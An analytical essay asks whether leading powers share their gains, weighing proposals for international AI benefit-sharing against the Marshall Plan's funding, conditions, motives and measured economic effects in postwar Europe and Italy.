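# Do leading powers share their gains? The Marshall Plan, Atoms for Peace, COVID-19 vaccines and the case of AI

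## The promise to share AI's gains and how past cases can test it

Benefit-sharing in artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that the countries and companies ahead in the technology should take deliberate steps to let others benefit from it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that a United Nations advisory body backs the idea for the sake of development, that OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and that Trump administration officials have favoured spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence. Whether the leaders share matters because so few countries are ahead. In January 2025, the companies building the most advanced general-purpose models were based mainly in the United States and China.

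Some AI leaders and policy writers argue that a democratic state or coalition should win a lead in AI and then share the gains with everyone else, or at least with everyone willing to cooperate. Nobody can yet observe whether such a coalition would keep that promise, but leading powers have previously held things that others badly needed. The United States had money and goods after 1945 and nuclear technology in the 1950s, and a small number of rich countries had priority access to COVID-19 vaccines from 2020. Their conduct is imperfect evidence of what a leader in AI would do.

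### What the proposals offer

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of AI chips, build larger systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use its lead to build military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of powerful AI for a growing circle of countries, provided they backed the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As the circle grew, adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they too would do better to stop competing and take the benefits. Amodei called the offer "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations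 in December 1953 to open civilian nuclear technology to other countries.

The benefits would be enormous if Amodei's expectations about the technology hold. By powerful AI he means a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at once. He thought perhaps half of the resulting health advances could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for developing economies was growth of 20 per cent a year, which he estimated would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output per person from about $2,000 to China's present level over the same period. It would probably take closer to ten years than five, because growth at that rate multiplies output by about 2.5 in five years and by 6.2 in ten, which turns $2,000 into roughly $12,400 before any allowance for a growing population. Amodei was clear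 that none of this would happen by default.

Amodei makes two promises in the essay. When he writes about poverty, he sets no political terms and says it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. When he writes about geopolitics, he offers the benefits as a reward for backing the coalition. Only the first promise would cover a malaria patient whose country declines to back it.

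A more detailed bargain had appeared that July in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), which asks states to make three commitments as a package. First, they would regulate frontier AI (general-purpose systems at the edge of current capability) at home to prevent catastrophes. Second, they would share the benefits of safe systems broadly. Third, they would coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the rest of the deal, using tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing. Each part supports the others, because the benefits compensate members for regulation and restraint, and control over chips gives the leading states something to withhold.

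O'Keefe is also more specific about the goods. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training and institution-building at home, and cash. The countries that gain most from AI by default would have to contribute. Member states in the Global South would be the main beneficiaries and would take the lead in saying what they want. Most states that accept the package could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies may. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe therefore makes safety regulation and non-proliferation the conditions of membership, whereas Amodei in 2024 asked for political support.

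Michel Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, bases his case for sharing AI's gains on American self-interest. He cites the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War, which he says sped Europe's recovery while strengthening US alliances, creating markets for American goods and stabilising a region where new conflicts might have started. He proposes that Washington offer other countries benefits in exchange for commitments on AI. Allies might get monitored access to private, cutting-edge models in return for domestic measures to stop the spread of weaponised AI. Competitors might get narrow AI systems useful mainly for defence in return for credible promises to halt certain dangerous projects and not to steal American models. His list of possible offers also includes money, electricity grids, military protection and seats on decision-making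 bodies.

Under all three schemes, Justen argues, a country that gives up its own AI programme in return for future access has to trust that the access will come, and a leader with a large enough advantage could break its word with few or no consequences. Other critics object to the strategy itself. Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, argues that a race for the lead would end with both sides losing control, and Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that sharing on American terms may entrench American dominance.

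### Whether Amodei has kept the offer

Amodei has written about the coalition several times since 2024, but has not always repeated the offer to share AI's benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he listed five defences against the use of AI to seize power. Democracies should refuse to sell China's government chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. They should use AI to strengthen themselves against autocracies, set hard limits on its use against their own citizens, build an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and keep a close watch on AI companies. The list includes the coalition and the denial of chips, but no offer of benefits to other countries. Amodei also described a different use for the democracies' lead, which was to "spend" a buffer of a few years on building AI more carefully. The essay discusses generosity mostly as philanthropy.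 Amodei praises the Gates Foundation and the American AIDS programme PEPFAR, and notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth.

Amodei renewed the offer in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with firmer conditions for joining. He made sharing AI's benefits one of six goals for a global coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would use trade and regulatory policy to spread economic gains faster inside the coalition, for instance by aligning their rules for approving medicines so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner. Amodei mentions developing countries in one sentence, where he says coordinated deployment could help bring them the benefits. In return, members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The coalition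 would start with like-minded democracies, admit others as they met its standards, and make "the costs of remaining outside" clear.

That is a narrower offer than the one of 2024, because the coalition would now mostly remove obstacles for its own members instead of distributing benefits. By the autumn Amodei was writing about how to slow AI down, and neither the three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) nor the five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) covers sharing benefits abroad. Those essays have a different subject, so it would be unfair to call the omission a withdrawal. Still, an offer falls short of a commitment if its best-placed advocate can drop it in one essay and restate it on new terms in another. Amodei also cannot bind a government, and a government would have to deliver most of what he proposes. The US government has issued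 its own invitation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) called on other countries to join the United States as partners in building AI.

### What counts as sharing

A fair test needs a stricter term than "sharing". Benefit-sharing means deliberate action by a leader to give others access to gains that they would otherwise get later, at a higher price or not at all. The leader deserves credit only for what would not have happened anyway. Suppose ordinary trade would bring a new drug to a poor country in ten years, and a leader's help brings it in four. The leader deserves credit for the six extra years of treatment, but not for treatment after year ten, which trade would have provided.

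Markets can spread a technology widely without charity. Amodei points to mobile phones, which reached most of sub-Saharan Africa because companies found it profitable to sell them there. Dennis and colleagues accept that markets might make AI benefit-sharing redundant too, since software spreads more easily than machinery and the main chatbots were already available in most countries when they wrote. They also give reasons to doubt this. Running AI takes computing hardware and a reliable internet connection, so countries short of both stand to gain less, or later. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people are at risk of exclusion.

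Exports are a grey area. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges Washington to promote American AI abroad, partly to keep Chinese firms from establishing themselves in foreign markets. A sale at the market price is commerce, however useful the buyer finds the product, but a sale can count as sharing if a government subsidises it or speeds it to a country that companies would otherwise have served last.

Power-sharing means giving others a say in decisions about a technology, as distinct from giving them its benefits. A clinic that receives free use of a medical AI system has a benefit, while a health ministry with a vote on which systems the developer may release has some power. For Justen, a transfer becomes power-sharing once it significantly changes the balance of strength between giver and recipient, so even money can qualify if there is enough of it and the giver cannot take it back. The two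 meanings overlap, and he admits that his boundary is blurry. The advantage of the first, narrower meaning is that an observer can check it by looking at who holds a vote or a veto. By that meaning, Amodei's coalition of June 2026 promises little power-sharing. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but that would not give them a say in what the leading country builds.

### Three channels and three past cases

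Dennis and colleagues sort the possible ways to share AI's benefits into three types: providing resources for developing the technology, giving access to finished systems, and distributing part of the financial proceeds. Each has a rough counterpart in the past cases.

| What the leader shares | Examples in AI | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Financial proceeds | Part of company profits or tax revenue, cash transfers, shares in AI companies | Marshall Plan: money and goods for Western Europe |
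| Resources for making the technology | Computing power, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods | Atoms for Peace: reactors, nuclear fuel and training |
| Finished systems | Applications, online access to a model, models that anyone can download | COVAX: doses of COVID-19 vaccine |

COVAX was the international scheme, begun in 2020, to buy COVID-19 vaccines and allocate them among countries. None of the matches is exact, because money can buy machines and machines come with know-how, so one programme may use more than one channel. The table still shows why a single precedent cannot settle the matter, since a government that readily gives away money may be reluctant to give away the means to make a weapon. Selection is also a problem, because advocates of sharing chose the Marshall Plan and Atoms for Peace, and people rarely pick precedents that undermine their case. Vaccines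 are a harder test, because in the first months the leading countries wanted the same doses for their own citizens.

Economists call such a dose a rival good, one that a person can have only if another goes without. A recipe is non-rival, since a neighbour can copy it and cook from it while the owner goes on using the original. AI involves both kinds of good. A developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, but the chips that run it can do only so much work at once, so capacity in use by one country is unavailable to others.

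Dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military or harmful purposes, presents a different obstacle. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, for example, and bomb-makers use it to make explosives. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, and Anthropic puts frontier AI in the same class. Its model Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. An attacker could use that ability to break into critical infrastructure, but the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. While a leader that holds a rival good has reason to serve its own people first, one that holds a dual-use technology has reason to worry about what the recipient will do with it, even when supplies are plentiful.

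### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each case, so that a large programme limited to a few countries is not mistaken for a general habit of generosity.

1. **How much did the leader give?** The sum means little until one sets it against what the leader could afford and what others needed.
2. **Whom did it reach?** Reach is the share of those in need whom a transfer includes. Aid that rebuilds a dozen countries can be a triumph there and still miss most of the world's poor.
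3. **How soon did it arrive?** A vaccine that comes after the wave of infection has passed is worth far less than the same vaccine six months earlier.
4. **On what conditions?** Conditionality covers the terms that a recipient must accept to receive or keep a benefit, such as inspections, trade rules or political alignment.
5. **How revocable was it?** Revocability is how easily the giver can withdraw a benefit after others have come to rely on it.

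Whether a giver can take a benefit back matters to both sides. O'Keefe worries that a state given chips or a copy of a model could leave the agreement and keep them, undermining the effort to contain dangerous systems. Recipients have the opposite worry, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main hazards of benefit-sharing, because a powerful state can threaten to cut off what a weaker one has come to depend on. Who bears the risk depends largely on the channel. A company can end online access to a model in an afternoon, but a giver cannot take back engineers' training. Nor can it recover money that a recipient has already spent, though it can withhold the next instalment.

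The list deliberately omits motive. Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls to share AI. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to shape the technology for themselves, without depending on foreign suppliers. Others want a geopolitical return, such as stronger alliances, wider acceptance of safety rules or bigger markets for their own firms. In practice these motives mix. O'Keefe, for example, calls it a moral imperative to lift the whole world economy with AI, and adds that doing so would serve American national security by offering an alternative to China's development schemes.

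Evidence of whether sharing helped has to come from what recipients got and what they could do with it, whatever the giver's motives. The Marshall Plan may have won the United States allies and customers, but the factories it helped reopen still produced goods for Europeans. A well-meaning power can still give too little or deliver it too late. Motive does matter to how long the sharing lasts. A leading power that gives to keep other countries away from a rival has less reason to continue once the rival drops out.

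## 1945 to 1952: how the Marshall Plan was decided and what it required

The Marshall Plan began in April 1948, and historians date its end to late 1951 or June 1952. It provided about $13.3 billion to 16 countries, mostly as grants. Three years earlier the United States had offered its closest ally much harder terms, and the contrast gives some idea of what makes a leading power willing to share.

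### The end of Lend-Lease and the loan to Britain

Under Lend-Lease, the United States supplied its allies with food, fuel and arms during the Second World War without asking for cash. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, President Harry Truman stopped the scheme. Britain had no say in the decision. *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* (Brown, 1945) records that a State Department official called on 19 August to make sure two American colleagues heard of it before the British did. By the evening of the 21st, Australia's legation in Washington was telling its Department of External Affairs (1945) that Britain was protesting.

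Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, gave the House of Commons the figures three days later, in a statement printed in Hansard (1945). Britain was spending about £2,000 million a year abroad, excluding munitions. Exports would bring in £350 million in 1945, and other income, most of it temporary, £450 million. That left a gap of £1,200 million. Britain now also had to pay for Lend-Lease food already in its warehouses or on ships at sea. Attlee had expected the scheme to end soon after the war but had hoped to be consulted first. He pointed out that Britain exported so little because the Allies had agreed that it should put its workers into the war effort.

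Truman had some excuse, since Congress had ruled earlier that year that Lend-Lease could not pay for post-war reconstruction. After Attlee telephoned him, his officials gave Britain time to set up its own purchasing system and agreed to handle its food orders in the meantime, according to the Manawatu Standard's *Effort to Ease Impact* (1945). Britain would still have to find the dollars to pay for its purchases.

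The economist John Maynard Keynes went to Washington that September to ask for them. According to a Federal Reserve account of the talks, Britain wanted $5 billion to $6 billion, as a gift or at least free of interest. The Americans insisted on 2 per cent interest, enough to cover their government's own borrowing costs. Britain then proposed $5 billion, with $2 billion of it as a grant, and the Americans refused. Within the American government, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve held out for $3.5 billion, while the State Department wanted to lend more. Truman settled on $3.75 billion in new money, plus $650 million of credit to cover leftover Lend-Lease goods and other surplus property.

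Under the UK Government's *Financial Agreement* (1946), Britain would repay the new loan in 50 yearly instalments from the end of 1951. Each instalment was $31.8 million per billion dollars borrowed, or about $119 million on the full sum, although the British had said they could afford no more than $100 million a year. In bad years they could ask to skip the interest. The terms were easier than a bank would have given, and *What's the Context* (2020), by British government historians, calls them "not ungenerous". Britain made its last payment in December 2006.

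The economic conditions were harder to meet. Within a year of the loan taking effect, Britain had to let holders of pounds earned in current trade change them freely into dollars. It also could not use import quotas to discriminate against American goods. American negotiators sought longer leases on military bases and favourable access to air routes and telecommunications for US companies. Britain made the pound convertible in July 1947, but so many holders wanted dollars that the government suspended convertibility after five weeks.

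### What changed by 1947

By then the shortage of dollars had spread well beyond Britain. Europeans needed American food, fuel and machinery, and many of these goods had no other supplier. They could earn dollars only by exporting, but their factories needed imported fuel and equipment before they could export much. In 1947 Western Europe's deficit in gold and dollars exceeded $8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). Industrial output had already regained its pre-war level in many countries, though not in France, Italy or West Germany. Governments had paid for that recovery by running down stocks and selling foreign assets, which they could not do for much longer.

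Bad weather made Europe's problems worse. In a speech that a newspaper reported as *Period Of Shock, Crisis Predicted For 1948*, Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, blamed two years of crop failures and the severest winter in half a century. He said Europe was "bleeding to death" financially because it was using money meant for new equipment merely to stay alive. Acheson also had American exporters in mind, since the United States was selling the world twice as much as its customers could pay for with their own sales, and that could not last without more American finance.

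American officials feared that hardship would bring the large Communist parties of France and Italy to power. Early in 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey. In March Truman responded by promising help to countries under Communist threat, a policy known as the Truman Doctrine. George Marshall, his secretary of state, was then in Moscow for talks on Europe's future. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), he came away convinced that the Soviet government wanted Western Europe's economy to break down. He returned on 28 April and the next day told the diplomat George Kennan to set up a planning staff.

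The United States had already supplied Europe with about $11 billion of aid between July 1945 and the end of 1947, more per year than the Marshall Plan would provide. But two-thirds of it was in loans, and most of the rest was emergency relief. A country short of dollars could buy food with a dollar loan, but it would later need still more dollars to repay it.

### From Marshall's speech to the 1948 Act

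Marshall made his offer at Harvard University on 5 June 1947, without naming a sum. He said the United States would help draft a recovery programme and support it as far as was practical, but European countries had to take the initiative and agree on a plan together. The offer was open to every European country, but the Soviet Union refused it and pressed its satellites to do the same.

Sixteen countries met in Paris on 12 July to work out what they needed. They first estimated Western Europe's dollar deficit for 1948 to 1951 at about $29 billion. American officials worried that they would get a shopping list, so the State Department set conditions for accepting the countries' report. The Europeans had to commit themselves to production targets, stabilise their finances, show more determination to cut trade barriers, look for other sources of dollars, take joint responsibility for the results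 and create a permanent organisation to run the programme. In September they asked for about $22 billion over four years, with $19 billion to come from the United States and the rest from the World Bank and other lenders. In December Truman asked Congress for $17 billion. Western Europe eventually received about 70 per cent of what it had requested from the United States.

Truman, a Democrat, faced a Republican majority in Congress and an election in 1948. Voters wanted tax cuts. Opponents called the plan a "socialist blueprint" and warned that it would cost every American $129. The administration responded by involving Congress from the start. Marshall met constantly with Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a former isolationist. At Vandenberg's suggestion, a committee full of industrialists examined the plan and concluded that the aid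 would be good for American business. Other committees studied whether the country could spare the goods and how the exports would affect prices at home. More than 200 members of Congress had visited Europe by the autumn.

A citizens' committee of more than 300 prominent Americans campaigned for the plan through speeches, petitions and newspaper articles. In early autumn only half of Americans had heard of the plan, and many of those opposed it. By December two-thirds had heard of it and 17 per cent opposed it. The administration also gave way on who would control the money. Many Republicans distrusted a State Department under a Democratic president, so Congress created a separate agency, the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA). Truman appointed Paul Hoffman, a Republican and the president of the Studebaker car company, to run it.

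In February 1948 Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and in March the country's non-Communist foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, was found dead below his window. The Senate passed the Marshall Plan bill on 13 March by 69 votes to 17, and the House of Representatives passed it on 31 March by 329 to 74. The Congressional Research Service credits the result to preparation, cooperation between the parties and the Prague coup. Neither chamber had voted on the bill before the coup, so the coup's effect cannot be measured. Public opposition had already shrunk by December 1947, which suggests that the coup did more to enlarge the majority and speed up the vote than to save a failing bill. Truman signed the Foreign Assistance Act of 1948 on 3 April.

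Congress authorised money one year at a time and stated that the law did not commit the United States to any particular sum for any country. European governments were planning four years of investment, relying on aid that Congress could decline to renew each year.

### What it cost and who received it

Estimates of total spending range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion, depending on the end date and whether related programmes are included. The usual figure of $13.3 billion covers April 1948 to June 1952. Five countries received almost three-quarters of it.

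| Recipient | Aid received | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.19 billion | 24% |
| France | $2.71 billion | 20% |
| Italy | $1.51 billion | 11% |
| West Germany | $1.39 billion | 10% |
| Netherlands | $1.08 billion | 8% |
| All others, including regional funds | $3.44 billion | 26% |

More than 90 per cent of the aid was given as grants. One breakdown gives $11.7 billion in grants and $1.14 billion in loans. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* explains that American officials kept the loans small because countries short of dollars would have struggled to repay them. The loans carried interest of 2.5 per cent from 1952, slightly more than Britain had agreed to pay in 1945, so the Plan's generosity came from its grants.

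The Marshall Plan's $13.3 billion, spread over four and a quarter years, came to $3.13 billion a year, or 1.2 per cent of 1948 US output of about $258 billion. The annual amount fell steeply, because the United States planned from the start to give less each year. The ECA had $6.22 billion for its first 15 months, equivalent to $4.98 billion a year, or 1.9 per cent of 1948 output. It had $4.06 billion (about 1.6 per cent) for the next 12 months and $2.25 billion (0.9 per cent) for the year to June 1951. Because the economy had grown since 1948, the last amount was an even smaller share of output at the time.

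The burden looks heavier when measured against government spending. The 1949 appropriation was roughly 12 per cent of the federal budget, according to a shorter Congressional Research Service paper. Taxpayers could notice an item that large, which helps explain why the administration campaigned so hard for it.

### How one shipment worked

The Plan paid for goods and rarely gave European governments cash to spend as they liked. Each grant then produced a second sum in the recipient country's own currency. Suppose that in early 1950, when a dollar was worth 350 francs, a French manufacturer wanted American machine tools costing $100,000.

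1. The French government includes the tools in its request for aid, and the ECA approves the purchase.
2. The American seller receives $100,000 from the ECA's funds. Because this is a grant, France owes no dollars.
3. The French manufacturer still has to pay for the tools. It pays its own government 35 million francs, the equivalent of $100,000.
4. The ECA notifies the French government of the amount of the grant, and the government deposits 35 million francs in a special account in France, called a counterpart fund.
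5. The United States may use 5 per cent of the deposit, or 1.75 million francs, for the ECA's local costs or to obtain scarce raw materials.
6. The other 33.25 million francs remain French, but the government can spend them only on purposes that the ECA approves, such as a power station or a railway.

The manufacturer paid full price. The gift was to France as a whole, which obtained machinery from abroad without having to earn the dollars first. The francs were already in France, so gathering them into a public fund, over which the United States had a veto, did not add a second gift of the same value.

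By the end of 1951 these funds held the equivalent of $8.6 billion, and the ECA had approved the use of about $7.6 billion. Roughly $4.8 billion went to investment, above all in electricity, transport and communications. Another $2 billion paid off public debt. Britain chose this use because its government thought spending the money would push up prices. American influence depended on how a country used the money. France accounted for half of the funds used for production, and the ECA had a real say in its building projects, but it had little influence over a government that only paid off debt.

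The 5 per cent share was small but useful to the United States. By August 1951 it had committed more than $160 million to raw materials, mostly in European colonies. Projects included nickel mining in New Caledonia and bauxite mining in Jamaica, so part of the money Europeans paid in for their aid helped supply American industry.

### The conditions

Each country had to sign an agreement with the United States before it could receive aid, apart from emergency supplies in the first months. Congress set out the main terms in the 1948 Act.

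- Governments had to stabilise their currencies, maintain a valid exchange rate and balance their budgets as soon as practicable.
- They had to work together to reduce barriers to trade, both with one another and with other countries.
- Aid depended on continued European cooperation through a joint body, which became the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC).
- American ships had to carry at least half, by weight, of the goods bought in the United States, as long as they were available at market rates.
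- Surplus American farm products had to come from American suppliers, with limited exceptions. At least a quarter of the wheat sent as grants had to go as flour, so that American farmers kept the by-products of milling for animal feed.
- Recipients had to help the United States obtain raw materials it lacked, and let American investors develop those materials on the same terms as local ones.
- The ECA had to refuse, as far as practicable, to deliver goods that a recipient would use to make products for non-participating European countries if the United States would itself have barred those exports on security grounds. In practice this meant the Soviet bloc.

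Governments also had to publish quarterly accounts of how they used the aid. Some purchasing rules worked against American sellers. For example, Congress wanted oil to come from outside the United States wherever possible because it feared shortages at home.

The United States could stop the aid if a country broke its agreement, or if changed conditions meant that the aid no longer served American interests. A cut-off would include goods already scheduled but not yet delivered. The ECA threatened Italy with a loss of aid for failing to adopt recommended programmes, and in April 1950 it withheld aid from Greece to force changes in domestic policy, but such cases were few. The aid was small compared with the recipients' own resources, and Washington could do little to make governments give up control of their exchange rates.

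Europeans had some influence over how the aid was divided. The ECA asked the OEEC to recommend a division, and after much bickering the OEEC's members agreed on a formula. But Congress had forbidden the head of the ECA to delegate decisions about the amount or method of aid to any foreign or international body, so the final decision stayed in Washington.

### Why the United States did it

Historians disagree about which motive mattered most. Benn Steil, in *The Marshall Plan: Dawn of the Cold War* (2018), treats the Plan as part of a strategy to keep Western Europe out of Soviet control. Michael Hogan, in a 1987 history also called *The Marshall Plan*, stresses an American effort to remake Western Europe's economies on the US model, with a large single market and close cooperation among business, labour and government. An older and more flattering view is that Americans wanted to relieve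 suffering.

Marshall gave the best-known statement of the humanitarian view at Harvard, where he said that the policy was directed against "hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos" and not against any country or doctrine (reprinted in MountainRunner's *Certain Aspects of the European Recovery Problem from the U.S. Standpoint*, 2015). The Act allowed emergency supplies to go out before the formal agreements were ready, and food, animal feed, fertiliser and fuel made up about half of the first deliveries. Their share fell to 27 per cent within about a year as deliveries shifted to machinery and raw materials. Need alone did not decide who received help. A month before Marshall's speech, according to the newspaper report *American Aid Policy*, Acheson said that the world needed more than the United States could supply, so he would concentrate aid where it would best build economic stability,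 democratic freedom and liberal trade.

The Act supports Hogan's case. In it, Congress declared that the United States had prospered through a large domestic market without internal trade barriers, and that Europe could gain in the same way. The ECA brought more than 6,000 European managers, technicians and workers to the United States to study American production methods, although technical assistance took less than half of 1 per cent of the money. American officials already wanted open markets before the crisis of 1947. In the loan talks of 1945, the State Department was willing to lend Britain more, on easier terms, in return for firm promises on trade and currency, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve bargained harder over the money.

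The case that the Marshall Plan served American security is supported by secret papers, which officials did not write to win votes. The U.S. State Department's *Résumé of World Situation*, written by Kennan's planning staff in the autumn of 1947, reported that the Communist advance in Western Europe had halted for the time being. It gave the prospect of American aid as an important reason, although no money from the Plan had yet arrived. It also described the danger of a Soviet attack as greatly exaggerated. Kennan's staff therefore saw the aid as a defence against Communists gaining power through politics, and hunger and unemployment mattered to them partly because they made that easier.

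The administration's public arguments are weaker evidence of the planners' motives, since it used every argument it could find. It told Congress that the Plan would prevent war, feed the hungry, unite Europe and open markets. It found that warnings about the Communist threat persuaded Congress most, but the planners did not always have the same reasons as Congress. The economist Cairncross, in *Marshall Plan*, describes the offer as a mixture of political and economic considerations.

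In 1945 Europe was already hungry, Attlee had put figures on Britain's need, and the State Department already wanted open markets, yet Washington insisted on a loan with interest. By 1948 it had come to believe that the Soviet Union would gain if Western Europe's economies failed, and it gave grants. Fear of Soviet gains therefore seems the best explanation of the change, although by 1947 American officials had also seen that loans were not closing the dollar gap. The economic aims that Hogan describes do more to explain the conditions attached to the grants.

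The Plan's last years fit Steil's account better. War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and in September the ECA told European governments that a growing share of the aid would go to rearmament. It suspended aid to Britain that December. By the end of 1951 a new Mutual Security Agency had taken over the programme. Half of the $525 million in grants that France received for 1952–53 was for defence.

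## What the Marshall Plan achieved and whom it left out

Western Europe recovered quickly during the Marshall Plan. Between 1947 and 1951, industrial output in the participating countries rose by 55 per cent, according to *The Marshall Plan: Economic Effects and Implications for Eastern Europe and the Former USSR* by Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan (1992). Farm output rose by 37 per cent in the three years after the bad harvest of 1947. West German industry, which in 1947 produced a third of its pre-war output, overtook its pre-war level. But Europe's economies were already growing before the first shipments arrived, and economists still disagree about how much of the recovery came from American aid.

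### Whether the aid caused the recovery

Alan Milward's *The Reconstruction of Western Europe 1945–51* (1984) makes the best-known case for doubting how much the plan contributed to recovery. Milward argued that recovery was well under way before 1948, and that Europeans had by then replaced almost all the factories, railways and other capital lost in the war. The output figures support him. European industry grew by 15 per cent in 1947, 16 per cent in 1948 and 14 per cent in 1949, so growth did not visibly speed up when the aid came. The countries that received the most aid for their size also did not grow fastest. West Germany grew faster than any other country with a modest share of the aid, while the Netherlands, whose aid came to about 4 per cent of national income, grew far more slowly.

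Although growth had been steady, it might have slowed in 1948 without aid. Much of the early growth came from repairing bridges, tracks and power lines, which Europeans could do only once, and they had paid for imports out of reserves that were running out. Eichengreen and Uzan tried to estimate the effect of aid by comparing countries that received different amounts. They looked first at the obvious ways aid might work.

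The aid raised growth partly by increasing investment. Aid worth 2 per cent of a country's national income raised its investment by 0.7 per cent of national income the following year, which added about 0.3 percentage points to growth. Aid averaged 2.5 per cent of the recipients' income, so the extra investment raised growth by half a percentage point at most.

Imports of scarce materials also mattered less than one might expect. Italy bought three-quarters of its coal abroad. In 1991 Eichengreen and another economist, Brad DeLong, estimated that without the coal the Plan paid for, Italy's industrial output would have been 6.8 per cent lower and its national output 3.2 per cent lower. These figures are upper limits, because they assumed that no factory saved fuel and that Italy did not divert its remaining foreign currency to coal. On public works, Eichengreen and Uzan found no sign that aid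 let governments spend more.

Their estimate became roughly ten times larger when they allowed aid to affect growth in other ways too. In Austria, where aid reached 7 per cent of national income in 1948, they estimate that it added seven percentage points to growth over the next year.

Their explanation is political. In 1947 several governments were holding prices down by law while printing money to cover their deficits. French farmers expected the franc to lose value and could find little to buy with it, so they fed their grain to cattle instead of selling it. Manufacturers hoarded stock for similar reasons. The remedy was to free prices, balance the budget and restrain wages, but each group wanted another to bear the cost. If workers, farmers and business owners together claim 105 per cent of what the country produces, they have to give up 5 per cent between them. Aid worth 2.5 per cent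 of output halves that sacrifice and makes a deal easier to reach.

DeLong and Eichengreen also saw the Plan as a way to promote market reform. The title of their 1991 paper calls it history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning aid tied to economic reforms. On this view, the money mattered more for the policies it helped governments adopt than for what it bought.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Italian firms built up their stocks in 1946 and 1947 and ran them down in 1948. In France and Italy food became cheaper relative to other goods after Marshall's announcement, although there was no news of a better harvest. The political evidence fits less well. Eichengreen and Uzan link the announcement to the exit of Communist ministers from the French and Italian governments. But the French prime minister dismissed his Communist ministers in early May 1947, and Italy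 formed a government without Communists at the end of that month, both before Marshall spoke at Harvard on 5 June. Hopes of American help may have influenced both decisions, and the aid probably made it easier to keep to unpopular budgets afterwards.

Eichengreen and Uzan also accept that Western Europe might have made the same reforms for its own sake, since support for markets was already widespread. Their large estimate is the growth associated with aid after controlling for investment, trade and public spending, so it cannot prove that reform caused that growth. The evidence that aid hastened recovery is stronger than the evidence for how much it did so. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* notes that most of the effects were probably temporary, which would mean that Europe returned sooner to a path it would have reached anyway.

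### Roads, managers and machines in Italy

It is hard to isolate the effect of aid by comparing countries, because they differ in so many other ways. *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023) instead compares 91 provinces within Italy, using records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects that the Plan financed there. The study still had to account for the possibility that officials sent more money to provinces with better prospects.

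They solved this problem by using wartime bombing. After Italy surrendered in September 1943, Allied aircraft attacked roads, railways and German troops to help their own armies advance. Where the bombs fell depended on the fighting and had little to do with a province's economic prospects. The heavily bombed provinces later received more reconstruction money. An extra 1,681 tons of bombs was associated with 22 per cent more in grants.

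Major crops increased by 10 to 20 per cent in provinces that received more money. The biggest gains were in goods that had to reach market quickly. Bianchi and Giorcelli report a threefold increase for perishable fruit and no clear change for nuts, which keep well. Farms bought tractors and employed 21 per cent fewer people, while industry and services hired more. These changes began only after the first new roads and railways opened, almost ten years after the first air raids, so they are unlikely to be a simple rebound from the bombing.

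The result may not apply everywhere. Badly damaged provinces had a reason to add lanes and second tracks as they rebuilt, and the same money might have achieved less where the old roads and railways were still usable. The study also cannot measure Italy's overall gain, because some of the new business in one province may have come from another.

Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied a smaller scheme that grew out of the Plan and ran from 1952 to 1958. Small and medium-sized manufacturers in five Italian regions could apply to send managers to American firms for training, to buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans, or both. In 1952, after the firms had applied, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget and restricted the scheme to five provinces, one in each region. Giorcelli compared applicants in those provinces, which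 received the help they had applied for, with applicants elsewhere in the five regions, which did not.

Studies of training often have trouble measuring its effect, because ambitious firms are more likely to apply and might have done well without help. The cut solved this problem, since both groups had applied for the same help and were very similar beforehand. Giorcelli collected balance sheets for the 6,065 eligible firms, from five years before the programme to 15 years after it.

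*How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, a summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that firms that sent managers to the United States became 15 per cent more productive than their comparison group within a year. The gap was 49.3 per cent 15 years later and still widening. By then 90 per cent of the trained firms had survived, against 68 per cent of the others. For firms that received only machines, the advantage grew for about ten years and then stopped growing. Firms that received both training and machines gained more than the two separate effects combined.

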